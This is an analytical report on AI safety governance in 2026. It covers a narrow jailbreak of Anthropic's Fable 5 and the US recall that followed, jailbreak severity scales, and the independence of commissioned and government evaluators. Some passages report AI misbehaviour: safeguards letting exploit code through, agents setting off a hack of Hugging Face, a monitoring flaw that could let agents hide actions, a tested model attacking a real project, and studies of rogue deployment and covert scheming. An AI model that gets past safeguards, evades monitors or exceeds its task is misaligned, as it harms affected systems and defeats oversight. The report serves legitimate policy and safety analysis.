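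Anthropic also wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that, before launch, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own teams had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. CyberScoop reports 1,000 hours of internal and external testing, though the two figures may count different work.

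A later outside test reached a similar result. In July the nonprofit FAR.AI used publicly described techniques to run 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that a search costing more than $14,200 found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fable 5 had its new classifier by then, so the result is weaker evidence about the safeguards it had in June.

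These tests do not conflict with Amazon's finding. Evaluators can spend thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak even when narrow ones exist, and Anthropic had warned at launch that people would find some narrow ones. The government needed to know how much harm this narrow bypass could do.

### Did it make attackers more dangerous?

Anthropic responded by giving the same work to other models. Several less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same software flaws that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

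This is good evidence that Amazon's examples contained nothing special. Anthropic had a stake in the result, but it named the comparison models, and anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test on them. Moussouris reached the same conclusion about the report.

But the comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, and the researchers' results are a lower bound on what the bypass could achieve. The same technique, used on harder software, might have produced results that weaker models could not match. To find out, an evaluator could test Fable 5 with the bypass, a weaker public model, and Mythos 5 with its safeguards reduced on difficult flaws. Anthropic would be right if the bypassed Fable 5 did no better than the weaker model, and the officials would be right if it came close to Mythos 5. Anthropic describes only the narrower comparison in its account.

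The example with exploit code is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's position. On 12 June the company described a demonstration that identified a few minor, already known flaws. On 30 June it disclosed the exploit code but still described everything the bypass had allowed as routine defensive work. Yet in a follow-up post on its safeguards, Anthropic listed exploit development among the activities that Fable 5 should block. The safeguards had apparently let through exploit code they were meant to block, although an attacker could have got it elsewhere.

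About 100 security professionals, from companies including Nvidia, Adobe and Google, sided with Anthropic, though for a different reason. In an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, they argued that Mythos-class models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", because other models had been doing such work for months. Anthropic maintains that Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, does this work more effectively than any other, and it relies on Fable 5's safeguards to keep that ability from the public. If Anthropic is right, it is still unclear from the signatories' argument how much of that ability the bypass could reach.

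The letter is also weak evidence about Amazon's report. Moussouris, who signed the letter, described her colleagues as convinced that the models were worth keeping "whatever the paper says". Their professional experience is much better evidence of what defenders lost when the models became unavailable.

### Did it justify a recall?

More testing could have narrowed this dispute but not ended it, because resolving it also depends on how much risk the government should accept and what would be lost in a recall. In his letter, which Reuters saw, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. Sacks argued that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was almost certain to be serious.

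The government had some reason to worry about access. In April, outsiders had used information from a data breach to access an earlier, restricted Mythos model. The news site Semafor reported that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of accessing Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the Fable 5 bypass, and that the company blocks use of its products from inside China.

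The order makes more sense if officials had two separate dangers in mind, theft of a model and a bypass of its safeguards. Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards cannot by itself explain why the government restricted both models. Fear of foreign access explains that better, but it does not explain why Fable 5 could return to users worldwide once Anthropic had blocked one bypass technique.

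Anthropic argued that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all releases of advanced models. The nonprofit AI Village, which runs public events where people try to break AI safeguards, helped draft the open letter. Its *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) agreed that determined attackers can get past safeguards, but pointed out that this is true of every such model. A rule that demanded perfect resistance could not be applied consistently. FAR.AI's later results support the point about consistency, although weak safeguards matter less on a less capable model.

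The recall also harmed security. Defenders use these models to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them, and AI Village stressed that many of the independent developers who maintain widely used software are not US citizens. Moussouris predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the bypass and that any attempt would weaken the model for defence. The new classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, so the fix worked better than she predicted. But she was right that it would weaken the model, because the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

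A short pause is easier to defend than a recall of nearly three weeks. On 12 June officials could not be sure how much the bypass exposed, and an attack, unlike a loss of access, cannot be reversed. If they believed anyone could use Mythos's full abilities, stopping access while CAISI checked would have been a reasonable precaution. But comparing Amazon's few examples with the output of other public models should not have taken long, and the result should have affected how long the controls lasted.

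Officials had little legal guidance. Lutnick relied on powers over emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used those powers before. Other specialists doubted that the rules cover models that customers use over the internet without receiving a copy. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department fairly regularly sends companies private letters requiring licences, for example for semiconductor exports to China, but that it had never sent one this broad.

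Some critics suspected a political motive for the export controls. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether the controls were based on objective security concerns. Sacks denied any connection with the earlier dispute. Axios, as cited by Kahn, reported that the administration was also annoyed that Anthropic had consulted Moussouris, whom it regarded as a "radical Democrat", an objection that did not address her technical findings.

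### Missing evidence

The government did not publish its order, and Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. At that point, officials had given the company only verbal evidence, and it had to work out which report had led to the decision.

At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and argued that the law did not require one, S&P Global reported. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that assessment was CAISI's job. His answer does not establish whether CAISI tested Amazon's bypass before Lutnick sent the letter.

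CAISI's opinion of the safeguards is known through Anthropic, which wrote in a post on 30 June that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic is unlikely to have invented this, since CAISI could have contradicted it while the company was trying to repair its relations with the government. But Anthropic chose what to pass on, and such general praise leaves out CAISI's methods, results and any reservations.

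If the description is accurate, the Commerce Department's testers admired the safeguards whose failure had prompted the department to act. They may have tested the old version only after the recall, or Lutnick may have relied on intelligence unrelated to the tests. A dated CAISI report on the bypass would help show which explanation is right.

### Anthropic's commitments to the government

When the controls ended, Anthropic made four commitments about how it would work with the government:

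- **Early access.** Government evaluators will be able to test models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, together with their safeguards, before broad release. Anthropic will assign technical staff to help them.
- **Faster warnings.** Anthropic will investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify officials and share new safeguards for independent testing. It will also give the government its reports on threats before publishing them.
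- **Joint research.** It will create teams to work on the government's priorities and provide computing power for official testing.
- **A common standard.** It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The first two commitments address weaknesses in the June episode, because officials would see the safeguards earlier and hear about a bypass directly from the developer. But officials had reportedly tested and approved Fable 5 before its launch, so early access alone would not have prevented the dispute. Officials also needed an agreed way to judge a bypass discovered after release.

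### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Developers and governments had no common standard for rating jailbreaks, and they did not always agree on what counts as one. Soon after Fable 5's launch, for example, a hacker claimed to have broken its safeguards by a different method, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic began drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

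An evaluator scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores. The table applies the criteria to Amazon's finding. The ratings are estimates from public accounts, not official scores.

| Criterion | What it measures | Estimate for Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models | Zero, if Anthropic's comparison captured all that the bypass could do |
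| Breadth | How many different targets or kinds of attack it works for | Low: it found several flaws, but through one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill with AI an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack | Medium: the technique was simple, but the researchers had to do further work by hand |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | High, since the press described it in June |

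A finding that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, regardless of the other three criteria. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding is therefore CJS-0. If an evaluator gave it even one point for capability gain, the other criteria would count, and a simple, well-known technique would score much higher. Evaluators can raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger, for instance because no fix will be available soon, but they cannot lower it.

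Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's example of Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before its disclosure in December 2021 would have given attackers a major gain. The same behaviour now scores zero because ordinary scanners detect the flaw.

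This is a sensible way to decide whether to recall a model, since a recall achieves little if attackers can do the same thing with another one. It also builds Anthropic's main argument from June into the scale. A government concerned with the total damage attackers can do may still want to act on an ability that several models share, though it would then have to restrict all of them. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees with Anthropic that the bypass was minor, but describes the company as trying to write rules for the whole industry.

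The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, released a later version, the Jailbreak Rating Framework, in November 2026. It has four very similar criteria, each scored from zero to three. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that the framework groups the criteria into severity and likelihood and treats capability gain as the most important. The Forum stresses that a zero means developers should handle the jailbreak through their ordinary security practices, not that it is harmless. The Forum has invited comments until 21 December, according to Kumari's *Explained*, and advises against relying on the framework before then.

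In the Forum's version, a jailbreak scores three for capability gain if it lets a model carry out cyberattacks about as well as it could without safeguards. Officials believed Amazon had found such a jailbreak, while Anthropic's account implies a score of zero. Using the framework in June would have shown officials and Anthropic exactly which measurement they disagreed about, but they would still have needed someone they both trusted to make it. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI and tests models for many developers before release, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers often contest the severity of what outsiders report and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards.

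## Does it matter that the developer chooses, pays and edits the evaluator?

The developer's control over the evaluator does matter, and payment may not be the most important part of it. In an experiment in India, pollution auditors reported far more honestly once factories could no longer choose and pay them. Trials funded by drug companies also favour the product more often than independently funded trials do. An AI evaluator that refuses payment escapes only some of this pressure, because it still needs the developer's permission to study unreleased models and to publish much of what it learns. Regulators should still want such evaluations, because developers show these evaluators evidence that few other outsiders see.

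### How an honest evaluation can mislead

A developer can get a misleadingly reassuring report from an evaluator who writes nothing false, perhaps just by choosing which evaluator to hire. Suppose five competent evaluators have different habits of prompting and scoring, and would put a model's success rate on a set of cyberattacks at 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 50%. A developer that knows these habits could hire the one who would report 30%. The report would be honest, but its figure would be ten percentage points below the average of the five. Nobody has shown that an AI company has done this, but Anthropic and OpenAI do choose their reviewers, and Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites experts who worry about that arrangement.

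A narrow brief can have a similar effect. OpenAI's outside assessments of November 2026 concentrate on safeguards and alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend), according to the company's announcement as quoted by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A clean result would be almost no evidence about whether the same models could help someone make a biological weapon, though the headline might still be that independent experts had found them safe.

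Evaluators may also run out of time or see only part of the record. In July 2026, autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models set off a hack that compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating. Reuters reported that they spent six days there over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. Less persistent investigators could have published a report that accurately described only the incomplete data. The investigators also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

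Evaluators who want to work with a company again have a reason to be tactful. METR accepts no fees, but it has described how this incentive affected its own work. Early in 2026 it assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that the organisation depends on good working relationships with companies, so it let participants leave the project silently, set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and each choice is reasonable by itself. But because participants could leave silently, readers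 cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then left because it disliked what METR was finding.

Finally, the developer may control what the public reads. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that it reports outside assessors' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", and OpenAI decides what is relevant. A developer's comments can also change how a report reads without removing any facts. After OpenAI's feedback on the Hugging Face report, METR and Redwood edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They said that nothing important to their conclusions was removed, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information.

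### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. On paper, auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and risked losing their licence for false reports. Yet factories often paid less for an audit than it cost to take the required measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

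Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
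- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched these repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

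The researchers also had the colleges measure pollution at a sample of plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors, so they could compare reported with actual pollution in both groups. Under the old rules, 29% of audit readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract less attention than very low readings. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance.

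Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They had good reason to, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

The same audit firms reported more truthfully at plants that had not hired them than at plants that had, so replacing bad auditors with good ones does not explain the improvement. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the result held when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets.

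The experiment tested the four changes as one package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The researchers have some non-experimental evidence that the second year's accuracy bonus helped independently. They also argue that the changes depend on each other, because auditors could still take side payments if they got a higher fee without repeat measurements, and would still want a reputation for leniency if there were repeat measurements without random assignment.

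### Sponsored medical trials

Medicine has far more data but no experiment. In 2012 Andreas Lundh and colleagues published a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, comparing industry-sponsored studies with others. Sponsored studies were 1.32 times as likely to report a positive outcome (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 1.44), according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. At that ratio, if 60% of independently funded studies were positive, about 79% of sponsored ones would be. The 2017 update covered 75 studies that together compared more than 8,000 trials, and its results were the same as or similar to those of earlier reviews, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

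The sponsored studies did not score worse for risk of bias, the usual measure of whether a trial's methods are sound. One possible explanation in the 2012 review was that authors drew conclusions their data did not justify. A regulator who checked only the methods or read only the summary would miss this.

Among the most cited clinical trials of 2019 to 2022, greater industry involvement was also associated with more favourable results. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of trials with only industry funding favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of trials that combined industry money with other sources. Similarly, 91.5% of results were favourable when at least one author worked in industry, compared with 78.8% when none did.

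These comparisons are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, because nobody assigned sponsors at random. Companies may pay for trials of the drugs most likely to work, in which case more of their trials would succeed even without bias. The pattern is also less consistent in surgery, where five of 11 studies found a significant link between sponsorship and positive results. Sponsorship is therefore a reason to examine a result more closely, but not a sufficient reason to reject it.

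### What carries over to AI

In Gujarat, audit firms that reported honestly under one contract reported falsely under another. A regulator therefore shouldn't rely on an evaluator's reputation, and needs to know the terms of each AI evaluation as well as who did it. Repeat measurement would also be useful in AI. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's tests, although the developer would have to cooperate if the model were closed.

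Other parts of the design are harder to copy. Two technicians with the same equipment can measure the true level of pollution at a factory's outlet. With an AI model, a second team might get a higher score only because it had a larger token budget. Paying evaluators to match that team's score could reward them for copying its setup rather than for finding out what the model can do.

Random assignment also needs plenty of interchangeable evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the experiment's first year. Few organisations can test AI for dangerous capabilities, and they specialise, so a regulator could not sensibly give a biology test to a firm that studies the inner workings of neural networks. Central funding would be easier to apply to AI, and some people have proposed it, but developers would still control access to their models.

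An AI developer's interest is also less predictable than that of a factory owner, who always wants low pollution readings. The developer may want regulators to think its model harmless and customers to think it extraordinarily capable, and some observers dismissed Anthropic's warnings about Mythos as publicity. Evaluators may also have their own interests. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months to study AI risks, and alarming findings might help such an organisation attract donors.

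For these reasons, nobody should apply the 29% or the 1.32 to AI reports. Complaints about AI evaluations in 2026 mostly concern access, scope and redaction rather than invented results. A donor-funded nonprofit with a public reputation is also in a different position from an audit firm that competes on price. But auditors and AI evaluators are both under pressure to please whoever can end the relationship, and no one has yet measured the effect of that pressure in AI.

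### What developers promised and what they agreed

In September 2026 the heads of two leading developers promised outsiders much more access. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for embedded evaluators who could publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access", and OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". At the end of the month, AI executives and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments that includes independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work.

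Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Anthropic had not yet settled what they could see or how they would report. More than 200 researchers signed a public letter setting out minimum conditions for such work, including independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

The companies were less generous in negotiations than in their speeches. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, and they discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. By 8 October, Anthropic's position towards some evaluators appeared to have changed.

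Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately characterise all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications. But for new firms, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. If Anthropic treats Faculty as new, its first embedded evaluator will have less freedom than Amodei's pledge implied.

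OpenAI replied that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. A project from that summer did not follow this practice. METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and gave the company a 61-page report. They agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose redactions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Both groups expected more transparency in future.

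On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models' inner workings during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what assessors may receive, which includes source code, training data and discussions with researchers, depending on the assessment.

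Apollo has published the most detailed terms. Six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This rule is useful because readers would at least know that something was missing.

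Critics said the agreements fell short of Altman's promise. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may interview, and if other employees approach Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, noted that OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

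OpenAI responded that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. That is a fair defence of a first attempt, but an employee with doubts about safety at the company may not want to speak if management knows about the conversation.

Regulators should look for financial ties besides fees, including a possible acquisition. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The main audience for Goodfire's findings will be OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Goodfire's refusal to sell is some evidence of independence, but a developer that might one day buy its evaluator can offer it more than a fee.

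METR's own projects show how much the terms can vary for a single evaluator that accepts no pay:

| Project | What the developer could keep from the public | What METR could disclose about it |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Parts of Anthropic's own report | METR saw the full text and judged the redactions justified on balance |
| Frontier Risk Report on four companies, February to March 2026 | Any non-public information about itself, and its participation if it left early | Redactions that METR considered highly relevant to its conclusions |
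| Test of OpenAI's monitoring, July to August 2026 | Everything beyond a broad summary, plus sensitive details in the summary | Nothing about redactions without OpenAI's agreement |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, August to October 2026 | Any non-public information, but not METR's overall conclusions about risk | Whether Anthropic had made redactions, and whether the findings relied on them |

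### METR's report on Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed is the best available test of what an unpaid evaluator can achieve under a developer's terms. METR spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research, because AI that greatly speeds up its own development could suddenly produce dangerous abilities. Anthropic provided data on training and computing, test scores for unreleased models and about 15 interviews with staff, but withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

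METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores, the rate of improvement was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI. It found no major obstacle to further progress over the next year but was not confident about this, because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work.

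In a separate review, METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report with other internal data and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", the news site KSL reported.

But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts METR's report at about 100 pages. The redactions covered METR's analysis of possible obstacles to faster progress and its detailed description of the data it had seen. In its summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, METR acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very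 unsure how to combine it, but other experts who might have helped cannot see it.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk that concerned METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though the company was still weighing the costs and benefits.

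McCandlish's argument is plausible, since a method for speeding up AI research could be dangerous if many people had it. But Anthropic profits from keeping such methods secret, so it should not be the only judge of whether safety requires secrecy. In 2025 METR, which had seen the redacted text, gave readers a second opinion by publishing its own judgment that Anthropic's redactions were justified on balance.

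METR's main finding, that Anthropic's research had doubled in speed, was only partly against the company's interest. It was awkward because Anthropic's chief executive had called in September for a slowdown. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome the news. METR also found that the company's risk report understated the acceleration, which is harder to explain as a favour to Anthropic.

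METR also seems to have discounted the most dramatic evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated this as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Mowshowitz adds that METR's researchers had not expected substantial acceleration before they saw the data. This makes it less likely that they simply found what they expected.

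A regulator could therefore rely on some parts of the report more than others. The increase in benchmark scores has a published estimate and margin of error, although the scores come from Anthropic and cover tasks that are easy to check. METR's conclusions about the causes and the lack of obstacles depend much more on hidden evidence. They are the opinions of well-informed experts, and a regulator should want to read the full report before basing a major decision on them.

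### Why commissioned evaluations are still worth having

METR could not have measured the acceleration so well without Anthropic's cooperation, which let it include newer models that Anthropic had not released. Including them made METR's figure higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that three of these models had finished training between July and October.

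Developers can also bring in specialists for problems that a general testing body may not know well. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists its July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage, which compared the model with recent OpenAI models and pre-release versions. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests in fields ranging from cyberattacks to planning laboratory work. OpenAI describes this kind of testing as open-ended, with outside teams using their own methods.

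These evaluators do report unwelcome results. In their test of OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected the safeguards it was using, though the evaluators had not verified the repairs. A developer that wants to fix its systems has reason to want bad news, even if it would prefer to hear it privately.

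Unfavorable findings from a commissioned evaluator deserve more weight than favorable ones, because the developer had opportunities to prevent or soften the unfavorable ones. But the published criticisms are only the ones the developer's terms allowed, so they cannot show how often others went unpublished. A regulator should ask for the contract, the original brief and any list of redactions before treating a favorable report as reassuring.

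The regulator should also ask for the unredacted report. Trade secrets are a reason to keep evidence from competitors, but a regulator can read it in confidence. The 100-page report on Anthropic and the 61-page report on OpenAI's monitoring already exist. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic to find out what it knows.

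## Why are government experts presumed neutral, and does the presumption hold?

Courts and regulators tend to presume that government experts are neutral because those experts have nothing to sell, owe a duty to the public and answer to elected officials. The presumption is a fair starting point, but particular facts can rebut it. In 2026 the US government was a customer and possibly a future shareholder of AI developers, and a rival of Chinese ones. Neutral evaluators can also run poor tests. In July 2026 a model that UK AISI was testing attacked a real software project, partly because of how the institute had set up the test.

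### Reasons for the presumption

An outside firm that upsets a developer may lose its next contract, while a scientist at UK AISI or CAISI earns the same salary whatever a test shows. In this respect, government evaluators resemble the pollution auditors in Gujarat once their pay came from a central pool. But engineers also checked some of those auditors' measurements, and nobody routinely repeats a government evaluator's tests.

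Public duty matters because most of the people a dangerous model might hurt are not the developer's customers. They are not party to the contract between the developer and its evaluator, and the state is supposed to act for them.

Government experts can also see intelligence about what hostile states and criminals are trying to do. An outside biologist may recognise that a model gives correct advice on growing a virus, but will not know that a particular group lacks that advice. Access to this intelligence makes government experts better informed about threats, but not more impartial.

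Finally, elected officials can replace the head of a public body and legislators can question that person in public, whereas a private evaluator answers to clients, donors or a board.

### Deference in American courts

American law makes this trust part of how judges review agency decisions. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a court can strike down a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", but it may not simply substitute its own view of the science.

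The Supreme Court addressed disagreement between experts in *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989). Environmental groups wanted the Army Corps of Engineers to extend its environmental study of a dam, because new documents from state biologists and federal soil scientists suggested that the dam would do more harm than the Corps had thought. The Corps considered the documents and decided that they did not justify another study, and the Court upheld that decision. It held that when specialists disagree, an agency may rely on the reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts, even if a judge would find the other side more persuasive.

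In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court accepted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's instruction that its licensing boards assume permanently stored nuclear waste would release nothing harmful. The Court wrote that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions within its special expertise "at the frontiers of science". A forecast of what attackers could do with a new AI model would probably count as such a prediction.

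*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended a different kind of deference, under which courts had since 1984 accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, but the ruling left deferential review of an agency's factual findings in place. A judge would therefore decide independently whether export law covers a model that customers use over the internet, but would still give considerable deference to the agency's finding on whether the model can carry out a cyberattack.

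A year later, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) strengthened deference to agencies on questions of fact. In a case about a planned railway in Utah, the Court told judges to give "substantial deference" to an agency's reasonable choices about the depth and breadth of an environmental review. The decision covers only environmental reviews, but if courts extended its reasoning to AI, a developer would find it hard to overturn a regulator's decision by arguing that government evaluators had run too few tests.

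None of these rulings is evidence that the agency's experts are right. The judges concluded that the decision belonged to the agency, which Congress had given the job, rather than to them. If the Corps had believed the biologists and ordered another study, the same rule would have protected that decision too. A regulator with two conflicting findings about an AI model, like the Corps, has to work out which experts to believe, and it can't settle that by pointing out that a court would probably uphold either answer.

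Deference also has limits. In *Marsh* the Court told judges to check that the agency had made a reasoned decision, not to defer automatically. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) it rejected the Commerce Department's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because that reason appeared contrived. But the Export Control Reform Act, which the department used against Claude Fable 5, exempts most decisions made under it from this kind of review. Anthropic could have challenged the department's legal authority or raised constitutional claims, but a judge was unlikely to examine the technical reasoning.

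### The government's own interests

A government that buys AI has a commercial relationship with the companies it tests. In February 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military use of the company's models. A federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) from the Brennan Center, a legal institute critical of the administration. Four months later another department restricted Anthropic's newest models. Allies of the administration denied a connection, and nothing published shows that CAISI's testers cared about the dispute. Still, a regulator should be as wary here as it would be of a private evaluator whose parent company was in a bitter dispute with the developer.

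Contracts can also make a government too lenient. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that giving the US government early access can help a developer win federal work. If officials come to depend on a favoured supplier's model, they have a reason to hope it passes its evaluation.

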